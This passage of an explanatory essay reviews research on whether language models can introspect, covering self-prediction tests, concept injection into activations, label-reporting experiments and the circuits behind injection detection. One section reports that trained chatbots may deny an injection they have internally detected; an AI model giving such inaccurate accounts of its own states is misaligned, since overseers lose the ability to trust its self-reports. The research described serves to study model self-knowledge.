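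To allow for this, Song and colleagues compared models that were similar to different degrees. They used 21 open models, some of which were almost twins. These had the same design and data and differed only in the random numbers from which their training had started. One of their experiments was about grammar, and used pairs of sentences that differed in a single feature, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". The researchers measured a model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave the two sentences:

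direct preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

If this figure is 3 in natural logarithms, the model gives the first sentence about 20 times the probability of the second. The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better, or whether a sentence was acceptable, and measured how strongly its reply favoured one sentence over the other.

If a model can introspect about its grammar, its replies should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues found that a model's replies matched the probabilities of nearly identical models, and of others in its family, about as well as its own. The match differed significantly only for models that were not closely related. They also found no evidence of privileged access in a second experiment, on predicting the next word.

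Comparing a model with a near-twin is a strict test, but the expected difference is small. Suppose a model's replies correlate at 0.5 with its own probabilities, and its twin's probabilities correlate at 0.95 with the model's. If the replies reflected the model's own probabilities, with some random error, we would expect them to correlate at 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475, with the twin's. An experiment could easily miss a difference of 0.025. The results for less similar models in the same family are harder to explain this way, because the difference should be larger.

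Song and colleagues also found, without relying on twins, that a model's replies agreed with its own probabilities at only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Both the replies and the probabilities were usually right about grammar, so the models seem to have understood the questions. A network calculates these probabilities as it reads, so the information was available, but the models seem to have made little use of it in their replies.

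### How much an outsider could work out

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, three of the same researchers and Harvey Lederman later proposed that a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than a third party could using the same amount of computation or less.

They tested models on their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a program picks each token. If z is the score a network gives a token and T is the temperature, the probability of picking that token is

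p = e^(z/T) / (sum of e^(z/T) over all tokens)

Suppose there are only two tokens, and the first scores 2 points more than the second. At a temperature of 1, the program picks the first token 88% of the time. At a temperature of 2, it picks that token only 73% of the time, so unlikely tokens become more common.

A model that has just written a wild and disjointed story might correctly say that its temperature is high. The temperature helped cause that report, so the model would meet an undemanding definition of introspection. But anyone who read the story could draw the same conclusion just as easily. Song, Lederman and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the subject to do better than a well-informed observer. They found that models could appear to introspect by the undemanding definition and still fail the stricter one, which matches what Morris and colleagues tested in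 people. A person who inferred from her own humming that she had a tune in her head would also fail the stricter definition.

### A test without special training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Me, Myself, and π*. They built a set of tests, Introspect-Bench, and gave it to ten models without training them to predict themselves. The models had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning, so they couldn't write out the behaviour first and then describe it.

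In one test, a model had to predict a particular one of the first ten words of its reply to a prompt. In another, it saw one of its earlier answers and had to identify which of five similar questions it had been answering. In a third, it wrote ten indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model tried to guess the word. Nearly every model scored above 90% on this third test, so it was too easy to reveal much. The fourth test was about moral dilemmas.

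On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. If there were no real difference, a result at least this strong would occur about 2% of the time. However, the advantage seems small. The overall score listed for self-prediction is 64.2%, and five of the ten models have higher overall averages.

Naphade and colleagues didn't control for how similar the models were, which is a serious omission given their choice of tests. They deliberately used questions on which models give very different answers, so that no model could succeed by repeating a common answer from the training data. But a model that just predicts that every model will answer as it would is then right about itself and wrong about the others, and the more the models differ, the larger that gap becomes.

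The test with moral dilemmas avoids this problem, because it compares a model only with itself. The researchers let a model reason about a dilemma ten times and recorded how often it chose each option. They then asked it, without letting it reason, to predict what it would choose after thinking. In a third condition, they just asked for an immediate choice. They measured the distance between the reasoned choices and each of the others using

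D = Σ p log(p / q)

Here p is the probability of each option after reasoning, and q is its probability in the prediction or the immediate choice. Suppose a model picks option A 80% of the time after reasoning. If its immediate choices are split evenly, D is 0.19. If it predicts that it will choose A 75% of the time, D is 0.007, so the prediction is much closer to its choices after reasoning.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed this pattern. Its predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that it had access to what it would decide later.

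The researchers' examination of another model, Qwen3-32B, suggests a less interesting explanation. When they asked it to predict its choice, its attention spread more evenly across the words of the dilemma. Imposing this broader attention pattern in the immediate-choice condition reproduced about 24% of the change in the model's preference. The researchers suggest that broader attention leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, the instruction may have improved the model's thinking about the dilemma, a first-order process, without giving it any information about itself. They could check this by asking the model what a careful person would choose after thinking. If that question worked equally well, there would be no need to suppose that the model had used information about its own future choices.

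Another of their experiments has the problem of causal bypassing. They trained a small model to reply to 500 questions with arbitrary words. Afterwards it was better at saying what the first or second word of its reply would be, although they had not trained it to do this. It may have learned something about its own behaviour, or it may have learned to associate each question with a word and produced that word whenever the question appeared.

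### Why the studies disagree

Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues did not. This can't fully explain their different results, because Naphade and colleagues found that models had an advantage over observers without such training. The choice of observer probably matters more. Song and colleagues compared a model with its closest relatives. In the other two studies, the observers could be quite different from the model, which gives the model an advantage simply because it is more like itself than the observer is. Binder and colleagues reduced this advantage by training the observer on the model's behaviour, but may not have removed it.

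The studies also measured different things. A model can predict its own answer by starting to work it out, and only a very similar model could do the same. But a model wouldn't normally give the probability of a sentence as an answer, so working out a reply to the question about grammar need not reveal that probability. A model could therefore be good at predicting what it will say and poor at reporting the internal quantities that Song and colleagues measured. Similarly, people can know which home they will choose without being able to say how their brain compared the two.

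Song and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so the leading models of 2026 might do better. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test on companies' models, because companies rarely release the near-twins and sentence probabilities it requires. A developer could train two copies of a new model from different random starting points and ask each to predict its own answers and its twin's, using only questions that the two answer differently. A model that assumed its twin would give the same answers would still be right about its own, so the developer would also have to check whether it could tell when their answers would differ.

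## Whether a language model notices changes to its own activations

In studies of self-prediction, researchers have to infer a model's inner state from its behaviour before they can check its report about that state. Researchers with access to the model's activations can instead set part of the state themselves, so they know in advance which report would be true. A hearing test works the same way. The audiologist knows when she has played a tone, so she can count how often the patient reports hearing it and how often he reports hearing one in silence.

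In a method called concept injection, researchers add a vector that represents a concept to a model's activations, then check whether the model reports the change. The prompt is the same whether or not they inject anything, so if the model can tell the two kinds of trial apart, its report depends on something inside it.

### Lindsey's experiment

The best-known study of this kind is by Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, who tested nine of Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey asked a model to talk about bread and recorded its activations just before it replied. He did the same for many other words and subtracted their average, which removed whatever the requests had in common:

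v = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

He then added a multiple of this vector to the activations at one layer while the model worked on a different task:

new activations = old activations + α × v

Here α is the strength of the injection. If one activation is 5 for "bread" and 2 on average for the other words, the vector contains a 3 in that position, and an injection of strength 2 adds 6 there.

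The researchers told the model in the prompt that they could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on some trials. They then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. They began the injection just before this question and continued it while the model replied.

Lindsey set four criteria for what he calls introspective awareness. A model's description of its state must be accurate, and the description must change if the state changes. A model that describes itself as a language model only because its developers trained it to say so would meet the first criterion but not the second. The state must also affect the description through a route inside the network. A model that infers something is wrong because it notices it keeps writing about bread would not meet this third criterion. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is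 in the state before it describes the state.

The last criterion explains why Lindsey asked a yes-or-no question. If someone injects "love" and asks a model what it is thinking about, it may answer "I am thinking about love" just because the injection has made the word "love" more likely. The injection doesn't make "yes" more likely in the same obvious way, so Lindsey took a "yes" as indirect evidence that the model had registered something about its own state. He acknowledged that he had not demonstrated this directly.

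### What the Claude models reported

A trial counted as a success only if the model wrote coherently, said that it detected a thought, and then named the concept correctly, without having mentioned the concept earlier. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. Other models succeeded less often.

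None of the models Anthropic had publicly released claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Their false-alarm rate is therefore probably below 3%, so a successful report from Opus 4.1 is more than six times as likely with an injection as without one. A denial is much weaker evidence that there was no injection, because the model also missed most injections.

The training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot made a large difference. Models that had learned only to continue text often claimed to detect thoughts that weren't there, and none had a detection rate higher than its false-alarm rate. Some versions trained to avoid refusing requests also raised many false alarms.

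In some failed trials, the injected word still appeared in the reply. After an injection of "ocean", the model once denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. After an injection of "amphitheaters", it began to deny detecting anything, wrote the word partway through and then changed its answer. Very strong injections made the model ramble about the concept or produce nonsense.

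An injection might make a model say yes more often, which would be a case of the causal bypassing discussed earlier. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered no, and the injections didn't make it say yes more often. He also considered whether the model claimed to detect a thought only because this gave it an opening to talk about the concept. When he told the model it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, its success rate was 18%, much the same as before.

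In another experiment, Lindsey wrote an irrelevant word such as "bread" into the model's side of the conversation and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said it was an accident. It was more likely to accept the word as its own if he had injected "bread" into its activations from before the word appeared. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" afterwards, didn't have this effect. The model seems to have compared the word with its earlier activations, which an observer reading the conversation couldn't do. It also made up a reason for having said "bread", much as people explained their preference for a photograph they had rejected.

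This effect was strongest when Lindsey injected the word at a layer just over halfway through the network. Injecting it at the layer that had worked best in the first experiment, about two-thirds of the way through, did not work. He concluded that the two abilities probably use different mechanisms, and that each may be quite narrow.

### Labels computed from a model's activations

Researchers can also ask a model to report a measurement of its activations without changing them. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) borrows this idea from neurofeedback, in which people see a reading of their own brain activity and learn to change it. For instance, someone afraid of spiders might look at pictures of them while trying to lower a "fear score" computed from a brain scan.

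The researchers gave models short first-person sentences describing moral and immoral behaviour. They recorded the activations each sentence produced and measured how far those activations lay along a chosen direction. They labelled sentences on one side of a cutoff 1 and the rest 0. They then showed the model a series of labelled sentences and asked it to predict the label of a new one.

They took one axis from a probe they had trained to separate moral sentences from immoral ones. The others were principal components. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, the second captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. Principal components often have no obvious meaning.

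Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, became more accurate as it saw more examples. It learned the morality axis fastest and did better on earlier components than on later ones. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that the model could monitor some of its activations but not most of them.

Lindsey had already noticed a weakness in this conclusion. The experimenters computed the labels from activations, but those activations came from the sentences. If most of the sentences labelled 1 describe cruelty, a model can learn to answer 1 for cruelty, and so could a person who had never seen the model's activations.

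### Predicting the labels without looking inside

Singh and colleagues tested this explanation with two controls. In the first, they randomly shuffled the moral and immoral labels before training the probe. The resulting axis was still a direction in the model's activations, so a model that could inspect its activations might in principle report where they fell on it. But the axis no longer corresponded to the meaning of the sentences. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have achieved by always giving the more common label.

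For the principal components, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the word representations before the network's layers had processed them. With the same number of examples, these classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. The results were similar for the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

The classifiers show that a model could have succeeded without monitoring its own activations, but they don't show that any model succeeded this way. The shuffled labels are better evidence of what the models did, because the models' success largely disappeared when meaning no longer helped. But this control doesn't rule out a limited ability to monitor activations, because Ji-An and colleagues claimed only that models could report some axes, and a random axis might be one that they can't report.

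Singh and colleagues also re-examined *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026), which studied conflicts between what a model had learned and information in its prompt, such as the false statement that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers measured how easily they could extract "Paris" and "Rome" from the model's activations as it answered, and sorted the results into three classes. After seeing 30 labelled examples, Llama 3 70B predicted the class for the true answer with 46% accuracy and the class for the false answer with 54%.

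Classifiers that received only the names "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55%. One likely reason is that models' answers about well-known things are harder to change, so the names alone indicate which answer will dominate. The classifiers learned from 450 examples, many more than the model had, so the comparison isn't equal, but their results still show that a model could predict the labels from information in the prompt.

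Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had also injected a vector for the false answer. The model's predictions changed to match, which they took as preliminary evidence of metacognitive monitoring. Singh and colleagues reply that a model predicting the class from the names would also change its prediction if someone altered its representation of one of those names.

Ji-An and colleagues asked models to control their activations as well as report them, for instance by writing a new sentence that would earn a particular label. But a model that has learned that label 1 goes with cruelty can write a cruel sentence, which will change its activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), which develops its own test of control, likewise concludes that the earlier results don't rule out superficial mechanisms.

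### A prompt that pushes the same concept

Concept injection avoids the problem with the labels, because the prompt contains no clue about whether the researchers have injected anything. Singh and colleagues accept that a model that detects injections has privileged access, but they question what it detects. In Lindsey's experiment, every injection also put the model in an unusual state, so a model that could detect only that something was odd would have done equally well.

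To separate these possibilities, they added trials in which they injected nothing but began the prompt with instructions such as "You are obsessed with sushi". They called this the gaslight condition. These instructions might put the model into an unusual state without anyone changing its activations directly.

Nobody outside Anthropic can run this experiment on the models Lindsey used, so the researchers tested models with public weights. When the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B behaved much as Claude had, with few false alarms and a fair number of correct detections. But they also reported injections on gaslight trials. Google's Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on none of the ordinary trials, 11% of the trials with a real injection, and 49% of the gaslight trials.

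A model might reasonably call an obsessive instruction an injected thought if no other answer fits. The researchers therefore told the models that they would sometimes manipulate the prompt instead, and gave them this as a third possible answer. None of the models could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, gave these answers with one wording of the prompt:

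| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Pushed the concept in the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

After the researchers injected a concept, Llama was about as likely to attribute the effect to the prompt as to report the injection. It answered "injection" more often after a real injection than after a gaslight prompt, but mostly because it detected injections more often than gaslight prompts. With the researchers' main wording, it did little better than chance and answered "injection" too often.

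A model can recognise a gaslight trial without introspection, because the instruction is in the text it is given. But the bottom row shows that Llama answered "nothing" on more than half of these trials, so it may have misunderstood the task. If it did, its reports of injections are less trustworthy, but the experiment is also a poor guide to what a more capable model could do.

The choice of layer may matter too. Singh and colleagues used the layer at which each model detected injections most accurately, which for Llama was layer 2 of 80. A change that early may have much the same effect as changing the words the model reads, so the two may be hard to tell apart. Lindsey injected concepts at much later layers. In another experiment, he injected a concept while Claude read an unrelated sentence. Claude could name the concept when asked what word it was thinking about, and could repeat the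 sentence exactly when asked to in a separate prompt, so the injection had not simply replaced what it read. This ability is related to telling an injection from a prompt, but the experiment didn't test that directly.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) studies this question in models that process images. The experiments vary the picture and the injected concept independently to test whether a model reports an injected concept as something it can see. Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for the corresponding human ability to tell what we perceived from what we only imagined.

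### Why accurate detection isn't enough

Even if a model could tell an injection from a prompt, Singh and colleagues would not consider this proof of introspection in the strong sense, because they also require the report to come from a second-order process.

They explain the difference with a simple rule. The norm of a list of activations measures its size, and is the square root of the sum of their squares. If a network had only two activations, 3 and 4, the norm would be 5. An injection that added 6 to the first would change them to 9 and 4, raising the norm to about 9.8. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm exceeds 8 would detect this injection every time, and its report would be true and would depend on the network's inner state. But the program would not represent that state as its own, just as a smoke alarm does not represent itself as being in a burning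 house.

This is a problem for Lindsey's use of a yes-or-no question. He reasoned that a model must recognise something about its state to answer "yes" when "bread" is injected. But the rule turns a change in the activations into a sentence about them without that recognition.

Singh and colleagues compare second-order processing to reflection in computer programming. Any program uses the values stored in its memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Singh and colleagues don't offer a decisive test for whether a language model does something similar, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another, but they describe evidence that would make it more likely. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and other parts of the network should use it, for instance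 to lower the model's confidence. Researchers should also be able to separate it from simple cues such as the activation norm, by raising the norm without injecting a concept and injecting a concept without raising the norm.

A broader definition of metacognition would leave out some of these requirements. Some of the researchers Proust discusses believe metacognition is a feedback loop that regulates thinking. Under that definition, an alarm could be part of metacognition if the system used it to correct itself. The rule in the example only prints a sentence, so it wouldn't meet that definition either.

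Singh and colleagues argue that the existing evidence doesn't establish that models can introspect, but they don't claim that models can't. They expect that researchers could train models to distinguish injections from prompts. They don't accuse Lindsey or Ji-An and colleagues of claiming introspection in the strong sense. Those researchers defined what they tested by what a model could do, but readers may take a phrase such as "introspective awareness" to mean more.

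### Detecting a change without identifying it

Lindsey's successful trials required a model both to notice an injection and to name the concept, which may be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested this in *Emergent Introspection in AI Is Content-Agnostic*, using 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its usable replies and Llama in 32%. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. In trials without an injection, the models never reported one, but there were only 30 of these trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

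About 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses tended to be common, pleasant and concrete words, and seemed unrelated to the concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partly recognised the concept, we would expect more near misses, such as "lake" for "ocean".

Lederman and Mahowald then found ways to change how often the model named the injected concept without changing much how often it detected the injection. When they made the model appear to have said the concept word just before the question, it became much better at naming the concept and only a little better at detecting the injection. When they stopped the injection before the model began to reply, it detected injections about as often as before but mentioned the concept less often, especially after injections at later layers. Correct guesses of the concept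 also tended to come later in a reply than wrong ones.

These results suggest that the models detected a disturbance and then guessed its content. The injection made the right word more likely while it continued, so a correct guess may show only that the injection was working. Lederman and Mahowald compare the models' guessing with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people often sense that something has happened in their minds and make up the details.

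They also used stricter controls for a tendency to say yes. At many layers, a model with an injection was as likely to say that another model had received one as that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where this problem was small, Qwen sometimes claimed to feel as though it had hands (29%) or agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow (16%). It reported its own injections more often than it made either of these claims, so a bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the whole effect. But the bias probably explains some of the effect, and it might not show up in answers to unrelated questions like the ones Lindsey used.

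The models may also have detected more than their answers showed. Even when they answered no, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as much as they did without an injection. Later layers then suppressed this tendency, so the answers alone would not have revealed it.

### The mechanism behind the reports

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) later looked for the parts of a network that produce these reports, mainly studying Gemma 3 27B. They found a group of internal features, which they call gates, that make the model answer no by default. Another group, which they call evidence carriers, responds to injections and suppresses the gates. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on the same gates. Naming the injected concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers, which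 fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

The researchers also tested whether detection depended on a single direction in the activations, which would make it look more like an accidental push towards "yes". Let A and B be the vectors for two concepts and d the supposed direction. Then

(B − A) · d = −(A − B) · d

A single direction that pushes the model towards "yes" can't be the whole explanation for its reports. If it were, then for any two concepts A and B, injecting A − B and injecting B − A would have opposite effects, so at most one of them should trigger a report. Among pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, both triggered reports 23% of the time.

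The circuit was missing from the version of Gemma trained only to continue text, which reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Another model's developers had published copies from each stage of training, and the ability to detect injections first appeared in the copy trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

Training can also hide the ability. Developers often teach chatbots to deny having thoughts or feelings, and that training may lead the chatbots to deny an injection they have detected. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activations associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 11% to 64%, and its false-alarm rate from 0% to 7%. We should therefore be as careful about a model's denials that it has inner states as we are about its claims to have them.

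Singh and colleagues describe this research as a first step towards the kind of evidence they want. It shows that detecting an injection involves an identifiable process inside the network, which can work even when the model fails to name the concept. But evidence carriers respond more strongly as the disturbance grows, so they could be alarms like the one in the example, each sensitive to a different kind of change. To show that the carriers represent the model's own processing, researchers would need to find that the model uses them for something besides answering questions about injections.

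No model encountered concept injection in its original training, so any mechanism for noticing it must have developed for another purpose or as a by-product of one. Lindsey suggests that the mechanism may detect activations that are abnormal for the context, but he doesn't identify its original purpose.

### Would people pass?

Nobody has given people the same test, but we can imagine it. Suppose a scientist makes you think of bread, on some days by stimulating your brain and on others by leaving a fresh loaf in the next room for you to smell. You might notice that bread was on your mind for no obvious reason, but you could easily fail to work out which method she had used, just as people often can't say why a tune has come into their heads.

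You could fail this test and still have metacognition, because you could be aware that you were thinking about bread without knowing what had caused the thought. Singh and colleagues likewise don't treat the ability to tell an injection from a prompt as a requirement for second-order processing in models. They use the test to find out what a model's report of an injection means.

People do better on the two conditions, at least for some kinds of self-knowledge. In the study by Morris and colleagues, people described their own priorities more accurately than observers did, which is evidence of privileged access. Evidence for a second-order process comes from people who catch their own errors, and from patients whose judgements of their memory are worse than their memory problems would explain. Some of these results have first-order explanations, so people meet the conditions less clearly than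 we might assume.

Whether people pass also depends on how human introspection works. Singh and colleagues criticise the claim that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their own states. If Carruthers is right that people infer their own thoughts from inner speech and other sensory evidence, people may not have such an ability either. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, adopt a less demanding definition for models, in line with accounts of human introspection that give privileged access a smaller role, but they take no position on how people introspect. By their definition, an accurate report counts as introspection if the state it describes helped cause it, so a successful report of an injection would qualify.

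Applying one standard to people and models means asking whether, in both, a separate process monitors their thinking and affects what they do next. Researchers could investigate this in Gemma by disabling the evidence carriers, much as they could disable parts of a network during the Delegate Game. If Gemma answered ordinary questions as accurately as before but became worse at recognising its own mistakes, the evidence carriers would seem to have a wider role in monitoring. If only its reports of injections changed, it would seem more likely that the evidence carriers only help detect injections.
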